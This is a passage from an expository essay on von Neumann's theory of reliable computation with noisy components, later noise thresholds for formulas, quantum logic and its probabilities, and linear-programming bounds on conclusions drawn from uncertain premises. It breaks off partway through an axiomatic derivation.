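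The number 1/6 comes from the case where each signal is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. A perfect vote of three multiplies the distance of that probability from 1/2 by about 3/2, and the organ's own noise, with error probability e, multiplies it by 1 − 2e. The vote therefore helps only if 3/2 × (1 − 2e) is greater than 1, which means e < 1/6.

This calculation covers only repeating a message. The inputs to an organ that does logical work may differ even when all are correct, so a single wrong input can make the output wrong. Von Neumann could only bound the output error by e + 3h in that case, so he alternated computing with voting. To protect a network, he made three copies of everything except its last layer of organs, took votes on their results, and fed the outcomes into the last layer. He then protected each copy in the same way. The error stays bounded if some h below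 1/2 satisfies e + 3h' ≤ h, which requires e < 0.0073. Organs with e = 0.01 can therefore preserve a message but are too unreliable for this method of computing.

Von Neumann did not regard 0.0073 as a fundamental limit, because one could vote several times between computing steps. The number of organs required was a more serious problem. Each further step of the calculation roughly triples it, so a calculation 160 steps deep would need about 10⁷⁶ organs.

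### Multiplexing

Voting also cannot make a network more reliable than its last organ. Von Neumann's solution was multiplexing, in which a bundle of N lines carries each message, so one failed organ affects only one line of the final bundle. He counted a bundle as true if at least 93% of its lines are active, false if at most 7% are, and a malfunction otherwise.

Von Neumann computes NAND for two bundles by pairing each line of one with a line of the other and giving every pair its own NAND organ. These N organs form the executive organ. Suppose both bundles are true but 5% of the lines in each are wrong. Even if every organ works, an output line is active unless both of its inputs are, so the probability that it is active is 1 − 0.95², or 0.0975. All the output lines should be inactive, so the share of wrong lines has nearly doubled.

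A restoring organ has to follow. It splits every line in two, shuffles the lines and sends them in pairs through another layer of NAND organs, which changes the fraction of active lines from x to 1 − x². A second such layer changes the fraction to 1 − (1 − x²)², which reduces 0.0975 to 0.019. With perfect organs, repeating the process pushes any fraction below 0.618 towards 0 and any fraction above it towards 1.

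The calculation requires the two lines in a pair to be independent, and the shuffling is meant to make them so. Von Neumann found it plausible that most complicated rearrangements would work, and later in the lectures he suggested a specific one, but he didn't prove that it works. He warned that without shuffling, errors could persist in a network with feedback. For instance, a NAND organ connected to itself is active at every other moment. If it fails once, it will be active at the wrong moments until it fails again.

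The organs' failures add errors at each step, and the number of wrong lines fluctuates randomly. As a fraction of the bundle, these fluctuations shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so in a large bundle they rarely exceed 7%. By von Neumann's calculation this works only if e < 0.0107. Above that limit, malfunctions remain too frequent however large the bundle is. For e = 0.005 he gave the probability that a multiplexed NAND operation malfunctions. Michael Godfrey, who edited the lectures in 2010, recalculated the figures from von Neumann's formula:

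| Lines in a bundle | Von Neumann's figure | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² | 2.98 × 10⁻² |
| 2,000 | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 3.08 × 10⁻³ |
| 3,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.68 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.10 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.90 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9.20 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 5.52 × 10⁻²³ |

The corrections hardly affect the conclusion, because the probability falls so steeply. Von Neumann considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating every five microseconds, that should run eight hours between errors. It would need bundles of about 14,000 lines, and 25% more lines would make it 1,600 times as reliable. Each original organ becomes 3N organs, here 42,000, and he called this impractical for the technology of the day.

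He thought such numbers less unreasonable for the nervous system, where the components are tiny. On his rough assumptions, a brain that made one serious error in 10,000 years would need bundles of about 28,000. But he doubted that brains follow so rigid a plan. Warren McCulloch's work with Walter Pitts on idealized nerve cells was one of von Neumann's starting points. In *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, McCulloch recalled that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings, which required better neurons than he could expect to find in a real brain.

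### Numbers as fractions of active lines

Multiplexing uses only two levels of activity and treats everything in between as a malfunction. Near the end of the lectures, von Neumann considered using the whole range, so that a bundle with 60% of its lines active represents the number 0.6. Three operations are easy to build:

- Any constant from 0 to 1: make that fraction of the lines permanently active.
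- A weighted average of x and y: take some of the lines from one bundle and the rest from the other.
- 1 − xy: pair the lines of the two bundles through NAND organs. With x = 0.6 and y = 0.5, about 70% of the output lines are active.

Von Neumann stated that combining these operations and taking limits yields every continuous function whose inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1. Ordinary addition is not among them, because x + y can exceed 1.

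Shuffling makes the activity of the two bundles independent, so x and y determine the result of combining the bundles, whereas P(A) and P(B) did not determine the result in the coin examples. Boole had to assume such independence, but von Neumann's wiring produces it. If the same bundle feeds both inputs without shuffling, the result is 1 − x instead of 1 − x².

The scheme's weakness is its accuracy. A bundle of N lines cannot represent differences smaller than 1/N, and random pairing raises the noise to the order of 1/√N. Von Neumann put the noise at about 1% for 20,000 lines. He wrote that after a moderate number of operations the levels would "resemble a random sampling of numbers" more than mathematics. One more decimal place requires about 100 times as many lines, whereas extending a digital machine from ten decimal places to eleven makes it only 10% larger, as he had pointed out in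 his 1948 address.

One remedy von Neumann described is a restoring organ with many stable levels, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, which pulls each bundle towards one of them. This stops the drift but rounds the values, so the system becomes digital again, with more than two digits. The original scheme is more promising for short calculations. He noted that a signal may cross only about ten junctions between nerve cells on its way from the senses to the muscles. Engineers now use a closely related scheme called stochastic computing, in which a random stream of bits represents a number by its proportion of ones, and a single "and" gate multiplies two independent streams.

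### The exact limits on noise

Von Neumann's noise limits of 0.0073 and 0.0107 depended on his constructions, so other methods might tolerate more noise. Most exact results concern formulas, which are circuits where each gate (the modern word for an organ) sends its output to only one other gate. Hajek and Weller proved in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (1991) that the limit for formulas of three-input gates is 1/6, whatever logical functions the gates compute.

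Hajek and Weller proved that formulas built from noisy three-input gates fail when the gates' error probability is 1/6 or higher. Their proof uses the fact that if the result depends on enough variables, at least one of them must pass through many gates to reach the output. At this noise level, no three-input gate preserves a bit better than a majority gate, so that variable's influence fades. Below 1/6, enough voting brings any error probability under 1/2 down near the level at which voting settles. A computing step therefore only has to be slightly better than chance, and they found a three-input version of NAND that achieves this.

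Hajek and Weller's result requires the gates to be "reliably unreliable", failing with probability exactly e rather than at most e. The construction depends on errors cancelling one another, so a gate that fails less often than expected can make the output less reliable. For gates that fail with probability at most e, Hajek and Weller could show only that the limit lies between 0.08415 and 1/6.

For NAND gates, Evans and Pippenger (1998), in a paper of the same title, found the exact limit (3 − √7)/4, or about 0.0886. They took over the name "probabilistic logics" and gave it a precise meaning. Each formula stands for a polynomial that gives the probability of the output "true". If two subformulas output "true" with probabilities p and q, their NAND does so with probability

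```
(1 − e) − (1 − 2e)pq
```

When e = 0 and every input is 0 or 1, this is ordinary logic. If both inputs carry the same signal, each step changes p to (1 − e) − (1 − 2e)p². A bit survives many steps only if p can alternate between a high and a low value, which requires 4(1 − e)(1 − 2e) > 3. Solving this inequality for e gives the limit. With e = 0.01, the two values are about 0.989 and 0.031, so true and false signals remain easy to tell apart.

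Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, proved that no other mixture of two-input gates does better in formulas and conjectured that the same limit applies to circuits in general. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates*, determined the limit for every odd number of inputs:

| Inputs per gate | Von Neumann's constructions | Exact limit for formulas |
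|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0107 (with bundles) | 0.0886 |
| 3 | 0.0073 | 0.1667 |
| 5 | | 0.2333 |
| 7 | | 0.2714 |

The limit approaches 1/2 as the number of inputs grows. The physicists Keith Brueckner and Murray Gell-Mann had earlier tried to show that enough voting units, each right only slightly more than half the time, would make a reliable computer. Von Neumann credited discussions with them in 1951, and Gell-Mann described their work in an interview for Web of Stories. For formulas, at least, adding more units of a fixed size is not enough, because the units must have more inputs as they become less reliable.

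*Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2023) studies two-input gates with a third signal value that marks an error. These gates can reliably compute true-or-false functions for any e below 1/6, nearly twice the limit for two-valued gates.

Reliability also requires much less redundancy than in von Neumann's tripling scheme. According to *Tradeoffs on the volume of fault-tolerant circuits* (2025), later work in his tradition showed that one can replace an ideal circuit of size V with a fault-tolerant one of size proportional to V log V.

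All these results assume that failures are independent, an assumption von Neumann called unrealistic. *Classical Adversarial Fault-Tolerance and PCPs* (2026) points out that repeating each bit many times does not protect against errors concentrated on the copies of one bit. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) builds the restoring organ into every unit of a network, so that the next layer corrects a single wrong copy by majority vote. But this does not increase the network's tolerance of systematic errors, which affect all the copies alike.

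Von Neumann was dissatisfied with his own treatment of error, which he called "ad hoc". He had long believed that error needed a thermodynamic theory like the one Leo Szilard and Claude Shannon had given for information, where the central quantity is the entropy that Jaynes later maximized. In his introduction to the lectures, he repeated the call for a thermodynamic theory and offered the lectures as building material for it. This is evidence against the guess, made by a commenter in the online discussion *Von Neumann's critique of automata theory and logic*, that he had abandoned the 1948 programme once he knew how to make errors rare enough to ignore.

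*Reliable computation by formulas in the presence of noise* (Pippenger, 1988) came closer to what von Neumann wanted, with an argument from information theory that applies to every type of gate. This generality makes the bound less precise, and for three-input gates it rules out reliable computation only when e is at least 1/3, twice the true limit.

### Unreliable machinery and uncertain propositions

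Von Neumann's lectures do what he had asked of a new logic in two respects, because they take account of the length of a calculation and allow every operation to fail. They also use continuous mathematics throughout. But they do not extend logic in the sense that Keynes, Jaynes or Van Horn intended. A network of perfect organs computes an ordinary truth function, and the purpose of multiplexing is to make a network of imperfect ones compute the same function almost every time. Nothing in the lectures says how strongly a premise supports a conclusion that does not follow from it. (Von Neumann's work on quantum mechanics was different, because there he looked for probability in the structure of the propositions themselves.)

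"Not both A and A" is logically equivalent to "not A", so if A has probability 0.5, Jaynes's robot must give both statements probability 0.5. Evans and Pippenger's polynomial for a perfect NAND gate with A on both inputs instead gives 1 − 0.5², or 0.75. This is correct for two separate lines that carry A and go wrong independently, but the probability then depends on how the formula is written and not just on the proposition it expresses.

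The probability that a network gives the right answer also differs from the probability that a proposition is true given the network's output. A reliable network has to give the right answer with high probability for every possible input, so its designer needs no prior over the inputs, but someone using the output to judge whether a proposition is true does need one. Suppose a network is wrong 1% of the time, whatever the input, and we use it on propositions of which one in a thousand is true. Among 100,000 propositions, about 99 of the 100 true ones produce the output "true", but so do about 999 of the false ones. By Bayes's rule, a proposition for which the output is "true" has only about a 9% probability of being true.

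## Von Neumann's search for one structure behind logic and probability

In von Neumann's 1952 lectures, probability enters only because components fail, and the logic stays classical. In his work on quantum mechanics, he had a more ambitious aim, which was to find a single mathematical structure that determines both which propositions about a physical system follow from which others and how probable each one is. He still described this as an open problem in 1954.

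The project began when Birkhoff and von Neumann asked, in *The Logic of Quantum Mechanics* (1936), what logical structure a physical theory has if it does not conform to classical logic. Their propositions are about the results of measurements. In classical physics, a system is always in one definite state, and a proposition corresponds to the set of states that make it true. "And", "or" and "not" then correspond to intersection, union and complement, as in a truth table with states in place of truth assignments.

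### Propositions as lines and planes

In quantum mechanics, a state is a direction in a space, and a proposition is a subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin, or the whole space. For example, if we ignore circular polarization, the polarization of a photon (a particle of light) is a line through the origin of a plane. A photon that has passed a polarizing filter is certain to pass a second filter with the same axis, and certain not to pass one at right angles. At other angles, the probability that it passes is the square of the cosine of the angle between the axes.

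Let P and Q be two lines at 45 degrees to each other, and let P stand for the statement "the photon is certain to pass a filter with axis P".

- "Not P" is the line at right angles to P.
- "P and Q" is the intersection of the two lines. This is just the origin, which is not a direction, so "P and Q" is never true.
- "P or Q" is the span of the two lines, the smallest subspace that contains both. Here it is the whole plane, so "P or Q" is true of every photon.

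One proposition implies another if its subspace lies inside the other's. Birkhoff and von Neumann showed that this holds exactly when the first is never more probable than the second.

The "or" is the strangest of these. Two lines together do not form a subspace, so the definition uses their span. "P or Q" is therefore true of a photon polarized along a third line in that span, even though neither P nor Q is true of it.

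The distributive law fails for the same reason. In classical logic, "Q and (P or not P)" is equivalent to "(Q and P) or (Q and not P)". Here "P or not P" is the whole plane, so the first expression is just Q. But Q meets both P and "not P" only at the origin, so the second expression is impossible. Birkhoff and von Neumann proved that the law does hold for measurements one can make together. They also remarked that logicians who doubted classical logic, such as the intuitionists, had usually attacked its rules for negation, whereas their own study of mechanics suggested that the distributive law was "the weakest link in the algebra of logic".

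### A rule that fails for probabilities and holds for dimensions

Classical probabilities satisfy

```
prob(A) + prob(B) = prob(A and B) + prob(A or B)
```

because the left side counts the cases where A and B are both true twice, and so does the right side. Now take a photon that has just passed a filter with axis P:

| Proposition | Subspace | Probability | Dimension divided by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
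| P | line | 1 | 1/2 |
| Q | line | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| P and Q | origin | 0 | 0 |
| P or Q | plane | 1 | 1 |

The probabilities of P and Q add up to 1.5, but those of "P and Q" and "P or Q" add up to 1. Counting photons cannot produce such numbers, because if all of 1,000 photons had property P and 500 of them had property Q, then 500 would have both. Holik (2013) writes in *Logic, Geometry And Probability Theory* that von Neumann considered the sum rule crucial for interpreting probabilities as relative frequencies.

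The last column does satisfy the rule, since 1/2 + 1/2 = 0 + 1. Dimensions satisfy it in every finite-dimensional space. For example, two different planes in three-dimensional space meet in a line and span the whole space, and 2 + 2 = 1 + 3. The normalized dimension is also a probability. Half of the photons in an unpolarized beam pass a filter, whatever its angle, so 1/2 is the right probability for each line when we know nothing about the polarization.

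### Why von Neumann turned away from Hilbert space

Most quantum systems need a space with infinitely many dimensions, called Hilbert space, which von Neumann had made the standard framework of quantum theory. In Hilbert space, one can no longer divide by the total dimension. Rédei (1998), in *Quantum Logic in Algebraic Approach*, explains why this troubled him. In the second of the three 1927 papers that Duncan (2024) translated in *Von Neumann's 1927 Trilogy on the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, von Neumann had derived the quantum probabilities from an imaginary collection of systems in which every state is equally common. To find the probabilities given some property, one keeps only the systems that have it and counts again. The initial collection therefore serves as a prior, but its total weight is infinite in Hilbert space.

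Von Neumann at first defended infinite totals by arguing that if a quantity is equally likely to be anywhere on an endless line, one can still compare two intervals by their lengths. But as Rédei points out, this does not help when a single proposition has infinite probability, because a relative frequency can never exceed 1. Von Neumann's theory included such propositions.

The difficulty also shows up in the logic. Birkhoff and von Neumann replaced the distributive law with a weaker one, the modular law:

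```
if A implies C, then  A or (B and C) = (A or B) and C
```

If the modular law fails, there are always three propositions A, B and C such that A lies strictly inside C, yet "A and B" is the same as "C and B", and "A or B" is the same as "C or B". Suppose a finite measure d obeys the sum rule, d(A) + d(B) = d(A or B) + d(A and B). Replacing A with C leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so d(A) = d(C). This is impossible if d always gives a larger subspace a larger value, so the modular law must hold for such a measure to exist.

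The modular law fails in Hilbert space. A span there must include the limits of its vectors, and Birkhoff and von Neumann constructed A and B so that sums of their vectors come arbitrarily close to a direction that neither contains. "A or B" therefore already includes this direction. Adding it to A gives a larger subspace C, but C and B have the same span as A and B. So no finite measure on all the subspaces of Hilbert space can behave like the normalized dimension.

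They kept the modular law as an axiom anyway. *The birth of quantum logic* (Rédei, 2007) reconstructs how their paper came about from von Neumann's 1935 letters to Birkhoff. In one he wrote, "I do not believe absolutely in Hilbert space any more." He argued that the properties of a system, which correspond to subspaces, are what is physically basic, and that one should extend these to infinitely many dimensions without losing the modular law.

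He and Francis Murray had just found a structure that does this, which they called a type II₁ factor. It is an algebra of operators on Hilbert space that admits only some of the subspaces as propositions. Each of these subspaces has a dimension from 0 to 1, and every value in that range occurs. One can picture the structure by starting with the plane and repeatedly doubling the number of dimensions. A subspace that fills half of the space at one step still fills half of it at the next. There are no lines at the end of this process, because one can always divide a proposition further. The dimension is finite and satisfies the sum rule. It also makes the previously infinite quantum probabilities finite, as *Quantum theory and functional analysis* (2019) notes.

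This measure is also the only normalized one that stays the same under every symmetry of the structure. Rédei compares it to the equal probabilities we give the faces of a symmetrical die. Jaynes used a similar argument when he swapped the labels of propositions. He had to decide from the information in each problem which changes should make no difference, whereas the structure of a type II₁ factor determines them.

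However, the factor restores the sum rule only for someone who knows nothing about the system. It contains propositions related as P and Q are, each with dimension 1/2, and once we learn that P is true, the sums are again 1.5 and 1. Later physics also did not give type II₁ factors the special place von Neumann expected. Rédei notes that relativistic quantum field theory uses type III algebras, which would be the most pathological under von Neumann's approach. *The Significance of Information in Quantum Theory* calls his choice of type II₁ a wrong step.

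### Strict logic and probability logic

Around 1937 von Neumann began a paper, "Quantum logics (strict- and probability logics)", that he never finished. Stacey (2014) quotes long passages from it in *Von Neumann Was Not a Quantum Bayesian*. The basic quantity is the transition probability from a to b, the probability of b if we know a is true. A value of 1 means a implies b, and 0 means a implies "not b". Strict logic consists of these two cases, and probability logic also includes the values in between. For example, P implies neither Q nor "not Q", and the same is true if we replace Q with a line at 10 degrees to P. Strict logic cannot distinguish these situations, but the transition probability from P is 0.5 for Q and 0.97 for the other line.

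In his 1932 book von Neumann had followed Richard von Mises, for whom a probability of 0.5 meant that the proportion of successes approaches 0.5 in an endless series of trials. That would turn probability statements into ordinary mathematical statements about limits. In the manuscript he rejected this view for two reasons. Taken literally, it requires an infinite sequence of physical systems, which he was not prepared to assume. And for a finite number of systems, we can say only that the proportion will probably be close to 0.5, which is another probability statement. He concluded that "probability logics cannot be reduced to strict logics" but that they form a wider system, and he identified this view with Keynes's.

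Von Neumann agreed with Keynes only in part. Keynes's probability is about justified belief, while von Neumann called the values between 0 and 1 new aspects of physical reality. He had argued in 1932 that quantum probabilities do not come from gaps in our knowledge, as Hoffmann (2024) recounts in *Analyse klassischer und quantenmechanischer Wahrscheinlichkeitsbegriffe*. Some interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic and reject this. He also kept some role for frequencies. At a conference in Warsaw in 1938, he said that logic had to include probabilities "in harmony with the ideas of J. M. Keynes", but also that the statistical statements of quantum mechanics are about large collections of identical systems.

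His new view weakened the case for type II₁ factors. Rédei thinks that von Neumann probably would not have considered giving up the frequency interpretation when he first met the infinite probabilities, and that this made a finite measure with the sum rule seem so necessary. If probabilities are not frequencies, it is much less clear why they should obey that rule. The remaining argument for these factors was that the measure is unique.

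### The 1954 address

Von Neumann returned to the subject in a 1954 address to the International Congress of Mathematicians in Amsterdam, published in 2001 as *Unsolved problems in mathematics*. He said that classical logic corresponds to a system of sets, and that one can put probabilities on such a system "in very many different ways". Carnap tried to remove this freedom by choosing weights, and Van Horn by adding requirements.

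Von Neumann saw no such freedom in the quantum case. Probabilities there depend on angles, and negation already determines which directions are at right angles. From these we can work out all the other angles, so the logical relations between propositions also determine the probabilities. In von Neumann's words, "logics and probability theory arise simultaneously and are derived simultaneously".

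The plane is an exception. Any two different lines in it meet at the origin and span the plane, so the logical relations show only which lines are perpendicular. If we swapped Q and its perpendicular with the line at 10 degrees to P and its perpendicular, every "and", "or" and "not" would work as before, but the probability of Q given P would change from 0.5 to 0.97. Von Neumann's claim is right in three or more dimensions. Andrew Gleason proved in 1957 that if probabilities add up for perpendicular subspaces there, they must have the form that quantum mechanics gives them. So if a line P has probability 1, the probability of any other line is the squared cosine of its angle to P.

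This result matters to anyone who wants logic to determine probabilities. In classical logic, a premise that leaves only one case open makes every other proposition certainly true or certainly false. The quantum counterpart of such a premise is a line, which leaves most propositions uncertain but fixes their exact probabilities. The result doesn't extend to weaker premises. If we know only that the state lies in a certain plane, we again need weights for the directions in it. A type II₁ factor contains no lines, so every premise there needs a prior of this kind.

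On Rédei's reading, von Neumann was looking for conceptual understanding, since Hilbert space was mathematically sound. By that standard he had good reason to remain dissatisfied, because the frequency interpretation had proved inadequate for his purposes and he never finished the manuscript meant to replace it with a logical theory of probability. He and Birkhoff had already ended their 1936 paper by asking what simple physical reason there could be for the modular law.

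Holik applies Cox's method to this problem, starting from a system of propositions in which the distributive law may fail. Holik assumes that if a and b are perpendicular, the probability of "a or b" is some function f of their separate probabilities. Since it doesn't matter how we group three propositions joined by "or", f must satisfy the associativity equation, and on a suitable scale it is addition. This gives the quantum rules, in which probabilities add for perpendicular propositions but there is no general sum rule. The derivation shows how much of Cox's result depends on his assumption of classical logic. But it takes the system of propositions as given, and von Neumann also wanted to know where that system comes from.

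### Logic or an algebra of measurements

Many people doubt that any of this is logic. They think the subspaces describe which measurements have predictable results, and that we reason about them in the ordinary way. Holik writes that quantum logic need not deny the classical logic we use when we think, because "logic" here refers to the organization of experience. The photon example supports this view. "The photon is certain to pass filter P, or it is certain to pass filter Q" uses the ordinary "or", and it is false of a photon polarized along a third line. The quantum "P or Q" is true of that photon, so it is a different proposition. The distributive law fails for the quantum "or", which is the span, but still holds for the ordinary one.

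Birkhoff and von Neumann were aware of the problem. They noted that in classical mechanics, independent observers can each make a measurement and then combine their results with "and" or "or". In quantum mechanics this works only for compatible measurements, and they left open what "and" and "or" mean experimentally in other cases.

Quantum propositions also lack the kind of "if" that deduction relies on. In classical logic, B follows from A and C together exactly when "if A then B" follows from C. Rédei proves that no "if" can have this property unless the distributive law holds. To see why in the photon example, let A be Q and let B be the impossible proposition.

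1. "Q and P" is impossible, so P would have to imply "if Q, then the impossible".
2. "Q and not P" is impossible too, so "not P" would have to imply the same conditional.
3. "P or not P" would then imply it as well. But that is the whole plane, so the conditional would always be true.
4. Therefore Q would imply the impossible, although some photons are certain to pass filter Q.

Suppes (1966), in *The Probabilistic Argument for a Non-Classical Logic of Quantum Mechanics*, thought there was a good case for a non-classical logic, but that Birkhoff and von Neumann had hardly made it. They spent less than a third of a page on the physical reasons, and he found even that unclear. His own argument relies on probability:

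- The working logic of a science that uses probability is the logic of the events to which it assigns probabilities.
- Every event in that logic should have a probability.
- In quantum mechanics, "the particle is in this region" and "its momentum is in this range" each have a probability, but their conjunction need not have one.

So the working logic of quantum mechanics does not contain every conjunction and is not classical. Suppes supported the third premise with a calculation that goes back to the physicist Eugene Wigner. For most states, the standard method for working out a joint distribution of position and momentum does not produce a genuine probability distribution.

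The system Suppes proposed always allows "not", but it guarantees "or" only for events that exclude each other. One example is the family of all subsets of {1, 2, 3, 4} with an even number of members. The complement of any set in the family is also in the family, and so is the union of any two that don't overlap. But the intersection of {1, 2} and {2, 3} is {2}, which is not in the family. Suppes noted that sets like these are enough for quantities defined in terms of position and momentum, but the full theory needs a more abstract algebra, which need not fit inside any classical one.

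Suppes's first premise answers the common objection that quantum mechanics can't have a non-classical logic because its mathematics depends on classical logic throughout. His claim was only about the events, not about the reasoning in the theory's proofs. So his argument gives a strong reason to use a different algebra of events in quantum probability, but no reason to change the rules for drawing conclusions from premises. It doesn't support Birkhoff and von Neumann's version of quantum logic either, because they included a conjunction for every pair of propositions. In their system "P and Q" has probability 0, whereas Suppes's argument suggests that incompatible measurements may have no conjunction at all.

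## Bounds that uncertain premises put on a conclusion

Birkhoff and von Neumann changed the propositions and the connectives. A more conservative approach keeps classical logic and attaches a probability to each premise. These probabilities determine the lowest and highest probability the conclusion can have, but usually not a single value.

### Boole's problem and Hailperin's solution

In *On the Theory of Probabilities*, Boole recommended treating the events with known probabilities as the basic ones, even if they first appeared in the problem as compounds. When the data did not determine the answer, he assumed independence. According to *George Boole*, a guide to his writings, he posed a problem about conditional probabilities in the 1850s that eventually led him to re-examine his work, because he had made unstated assumptions.

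He also found bounds that need no such assumption. Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra (2026), in *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard*, credit him with the bounds on the probability that at least one of several events occurs. This probability is at least the highest of the individual probabilities and at most their sum. For example, if three events have probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the probability that at least one occurs is between 0.3 and 0.6. Maurice Fréchet later proved that no tighter bounds follow from the individual probabilities alone.

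In 1965 the logician Theodore Hailperin published a method that works for any premises and any conclusion in propositional logic:

1. Give every truth assignment an unknown weight. No weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1.
2. Turn each premise into an equation. If a proposition has probability 0.9, the weights of the cases in which it is true must add up to 0.9.
3. Find the smallest and the largest total weight that the cases in which the conclusion is true can have.

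The equations add unknowns but never multiply them together, so step 3 is a linear programming problem, which standard software can solve. Premises can also be inequalities, such as "A has a probability of at least 0.9".

Modus ponens is a good first example. Suppose P(A) = 0.9 and P(A → B) = 0.8, and we want P(B).

| Case | A | B | A → B | Weight | Weights when P(B) is lowest | Weights when P(B) is highest |
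|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | w₁ | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | true | false | false | w₂ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | false | true | true | w₃ | 0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | false | false | true | w₄ | 0.1 | 0 |

A → B is false only in case 2, so w₂ = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Since w₁ + w₂ = 0.9, w₁ must be 0.7. That leaves 0.1 for cases 3 and 4 together, and the premises don't restrict how they share it. B is true in cases 1 and 3, so P(B) = 0.7 + w₃, which can be anything from 0.7 to 0.8. In general,

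```
P(A) + P(A → B) − 1  ≤  P(B)  ≤  P(A → B)
```

If both premises have probability 1, both bounds are 1, which is ordinary modus ponens. The equations also show when the probabilities assigned to the premises are inconsistent. For example, if P(A) = 0.1 and P(A → B) = 0.8, w₁ would have to be −0.1, which is impossible. A → B is true whenever A is false, so its probability must be at least 0.9.

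### The Pinference package and Monty Hall

Pinference, a package for the statistical language R, does these calculations automatically. Its guide, *Probability bounds of logical expressions*, presents the probability calculus as an extension of propositional logic and compares it with the sequent calculus. Where a sequent calculus has I ⊢ a, the guide writes P(a|I) = 1. An inference in the sequent calculus then has a counterpart in probabilities:

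```
I ⊢ a      c, I ⊢ a → b          P(a|I) = 1      P(a → b|c and I) = 1
-----------------------          ------------------------------------
       c, I ⊢ b                           P(b|c and I) = 1
```

The version on the right requires c to have a probability above zero given I, since otherwise P(b|c and I) is undefined. In exchange, it allows numbers other than 1. The guide's simplest example infers P(a and b|I) = 0.06 from P(a|I) = 0.3 and P(b|a and I) = 0.2. (It also includes a variant of the cut rule, but with "A and X" in a premise where the sequent calculus has "A or X". With "and", the other premise is superfluous.)

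The linear method also works with conditional probabilities whose values are known. For example, P(b|a) = 0.2 means that P(a and b) is 0.2 times P(a), which is a linear equation in the weights. The package's manual, *Probability Inference for Propositional Logic*, also permits a premise that equates two unknown conditional probabilities, but only if both have the same proposition to the right of the bar, so that the divisor cancels.

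The guide's main example is the Monty Hall problem. A car is behind one of three doors and there are goats behind the others. You pick door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and reveals a goat. Should you switch to door 2? The guide describes the game with seven basic propositions, three for where the car is, three for which door the host opens and one for your choice, and then imposes these constraints:

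- The car is behind exactly one door, and each door is equally probable, both before you choose and given your choice.
- The host opens exactly one door, which is never yours and never the one with the car.
- If the car is behind your door, the host is equally likely to open either of the other two.

The lower and upper bounds on the probability that the car is behind door 2 are then both 2/3, the well-known answer. If we leave out the last constraint, the bounds become 1/2 and 1.

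In the Monty Hall puzzle, suppose the player picks door 1 and the host opens door 3. Let q be the probability that the host opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. By Bayes's rule, the probability that switching wins is 1/(1 + q). This is 1/2 if the host always opens door 3 when he can (q = 1), and 1 if he opens it only when he has to (q = 0). The answer 2/3 assumes q = 1/2, which the puzzle doesn't usually state. But switching is at least as good as staying for every value of q, so the player can decide without knowing it.

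In a variation, the host stumbles on the way to the doors, so if the car is behind door 2 or 3, there is a 10% chance that he opens that door by accident. If he opens door 3 and reveals a goat, the probability that the car is behind door 2 is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64. If the chance of an accident is 50%, that probability falls to 1/2.

### Nilsson's probabilistic logic

The computer scientist Nils Nilsson wanted a logic for expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, who are rarely certain of them. In *Probabilistic Logic* (1986), he builds a tree of the possible truth values of the sentences in an argument and removes every branch that contains a contradiction. For A, A → B and B, four of the eight combinations are consistent. Plotted as points with coordinates 0 or 1, these four are the corners of a tetrahedron. Probabilities for the three sentences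 are consistent exactly when the point with those coordinates lies inside the tetrahedron or on its surface. When an expert's probabilities give a point outside it, he suggests moving them to a nearby consistent point.

Nilsson called the probability of a sentence its truth value. The two-coin examples rule out this reading, but his calculations don't depend on it. Hailperin's *Probability logic* (1984) is more careful on this point. Its system is not truth-functional, although it resembles a logic with many truth values.

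New premises can never widen Nilsson's bounds, because each one only removes some of the remaining possibilities. Deduction has a similar property, and Keynes thought probable reasoning could not have it. Nilsson's bounds have it because "P(B) is between 0.7 and 0.8" follows from the premises with certainty, even though B does not. Learning a fact is different from adding a premise. If we learn that A is false, we can't add P(A) = 0, because that would contradict the premise P(A) = 0.9. We have to calculate P(B|not A) instead, and in the modus ponens example that can be anything from 0 to 1.

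To get a single number, Nilsson used maximum entropy, the principle Jaynes had applied to the die. In the modus ponens example, the premises leave open only how the last 0.1 is divided between cases 3 and 4. Entropy is greatest when they get 0.05 each, so P(B) = 0.75, the midpoint of the interval. This amounts to assuming that P(B|not A) is 1/2.

Nilsson also used a method called projection, which approximates the truth values of B by a weighted sum of the truth values of the premises. It gives P(B) ≈ P(A)/2 + P(A → B) − 1/2, which is again 0.75. *A Note on Probabilistic Logic* (McLeish, 1988) gives conditions under which projection and maximum entropy agree, but they can also differ badly. If A and B each have probability 0.9, the probability of "A and B" must be between 0.8 and 0.9. Maximum entropy and Boole's principle both give 0.81, the value for independent propositions, while projection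 gives 0.65, which is below the lower bound.

### A complete system of axioms

Linear programming finds the bounds but doesn't derive them from rules, as a logician would like. Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo (1990), in *A logic for reasoning about probabilities*, supplied the rules. The statements of their logic are linear inequalities between probabilities, such as P(A) + 2P(B) ≥ 1, and the compounds that "and", "or" and "not" form from them. Each such statement is simply true or false under a given probability function, so classical logic applies to it. Besides classical logic and the laws of linear inequalities, the system needs only four axioms:

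- P(A) ≥ 0.
- P(A or not A) = 1.
- P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).
- Logically equivalent propositions have equal probabilities.

From these we can derive the lower bound for modus ponens without listing any cases:

1. By the third axiom, P(A and B) = P(A) − P(A and not B).
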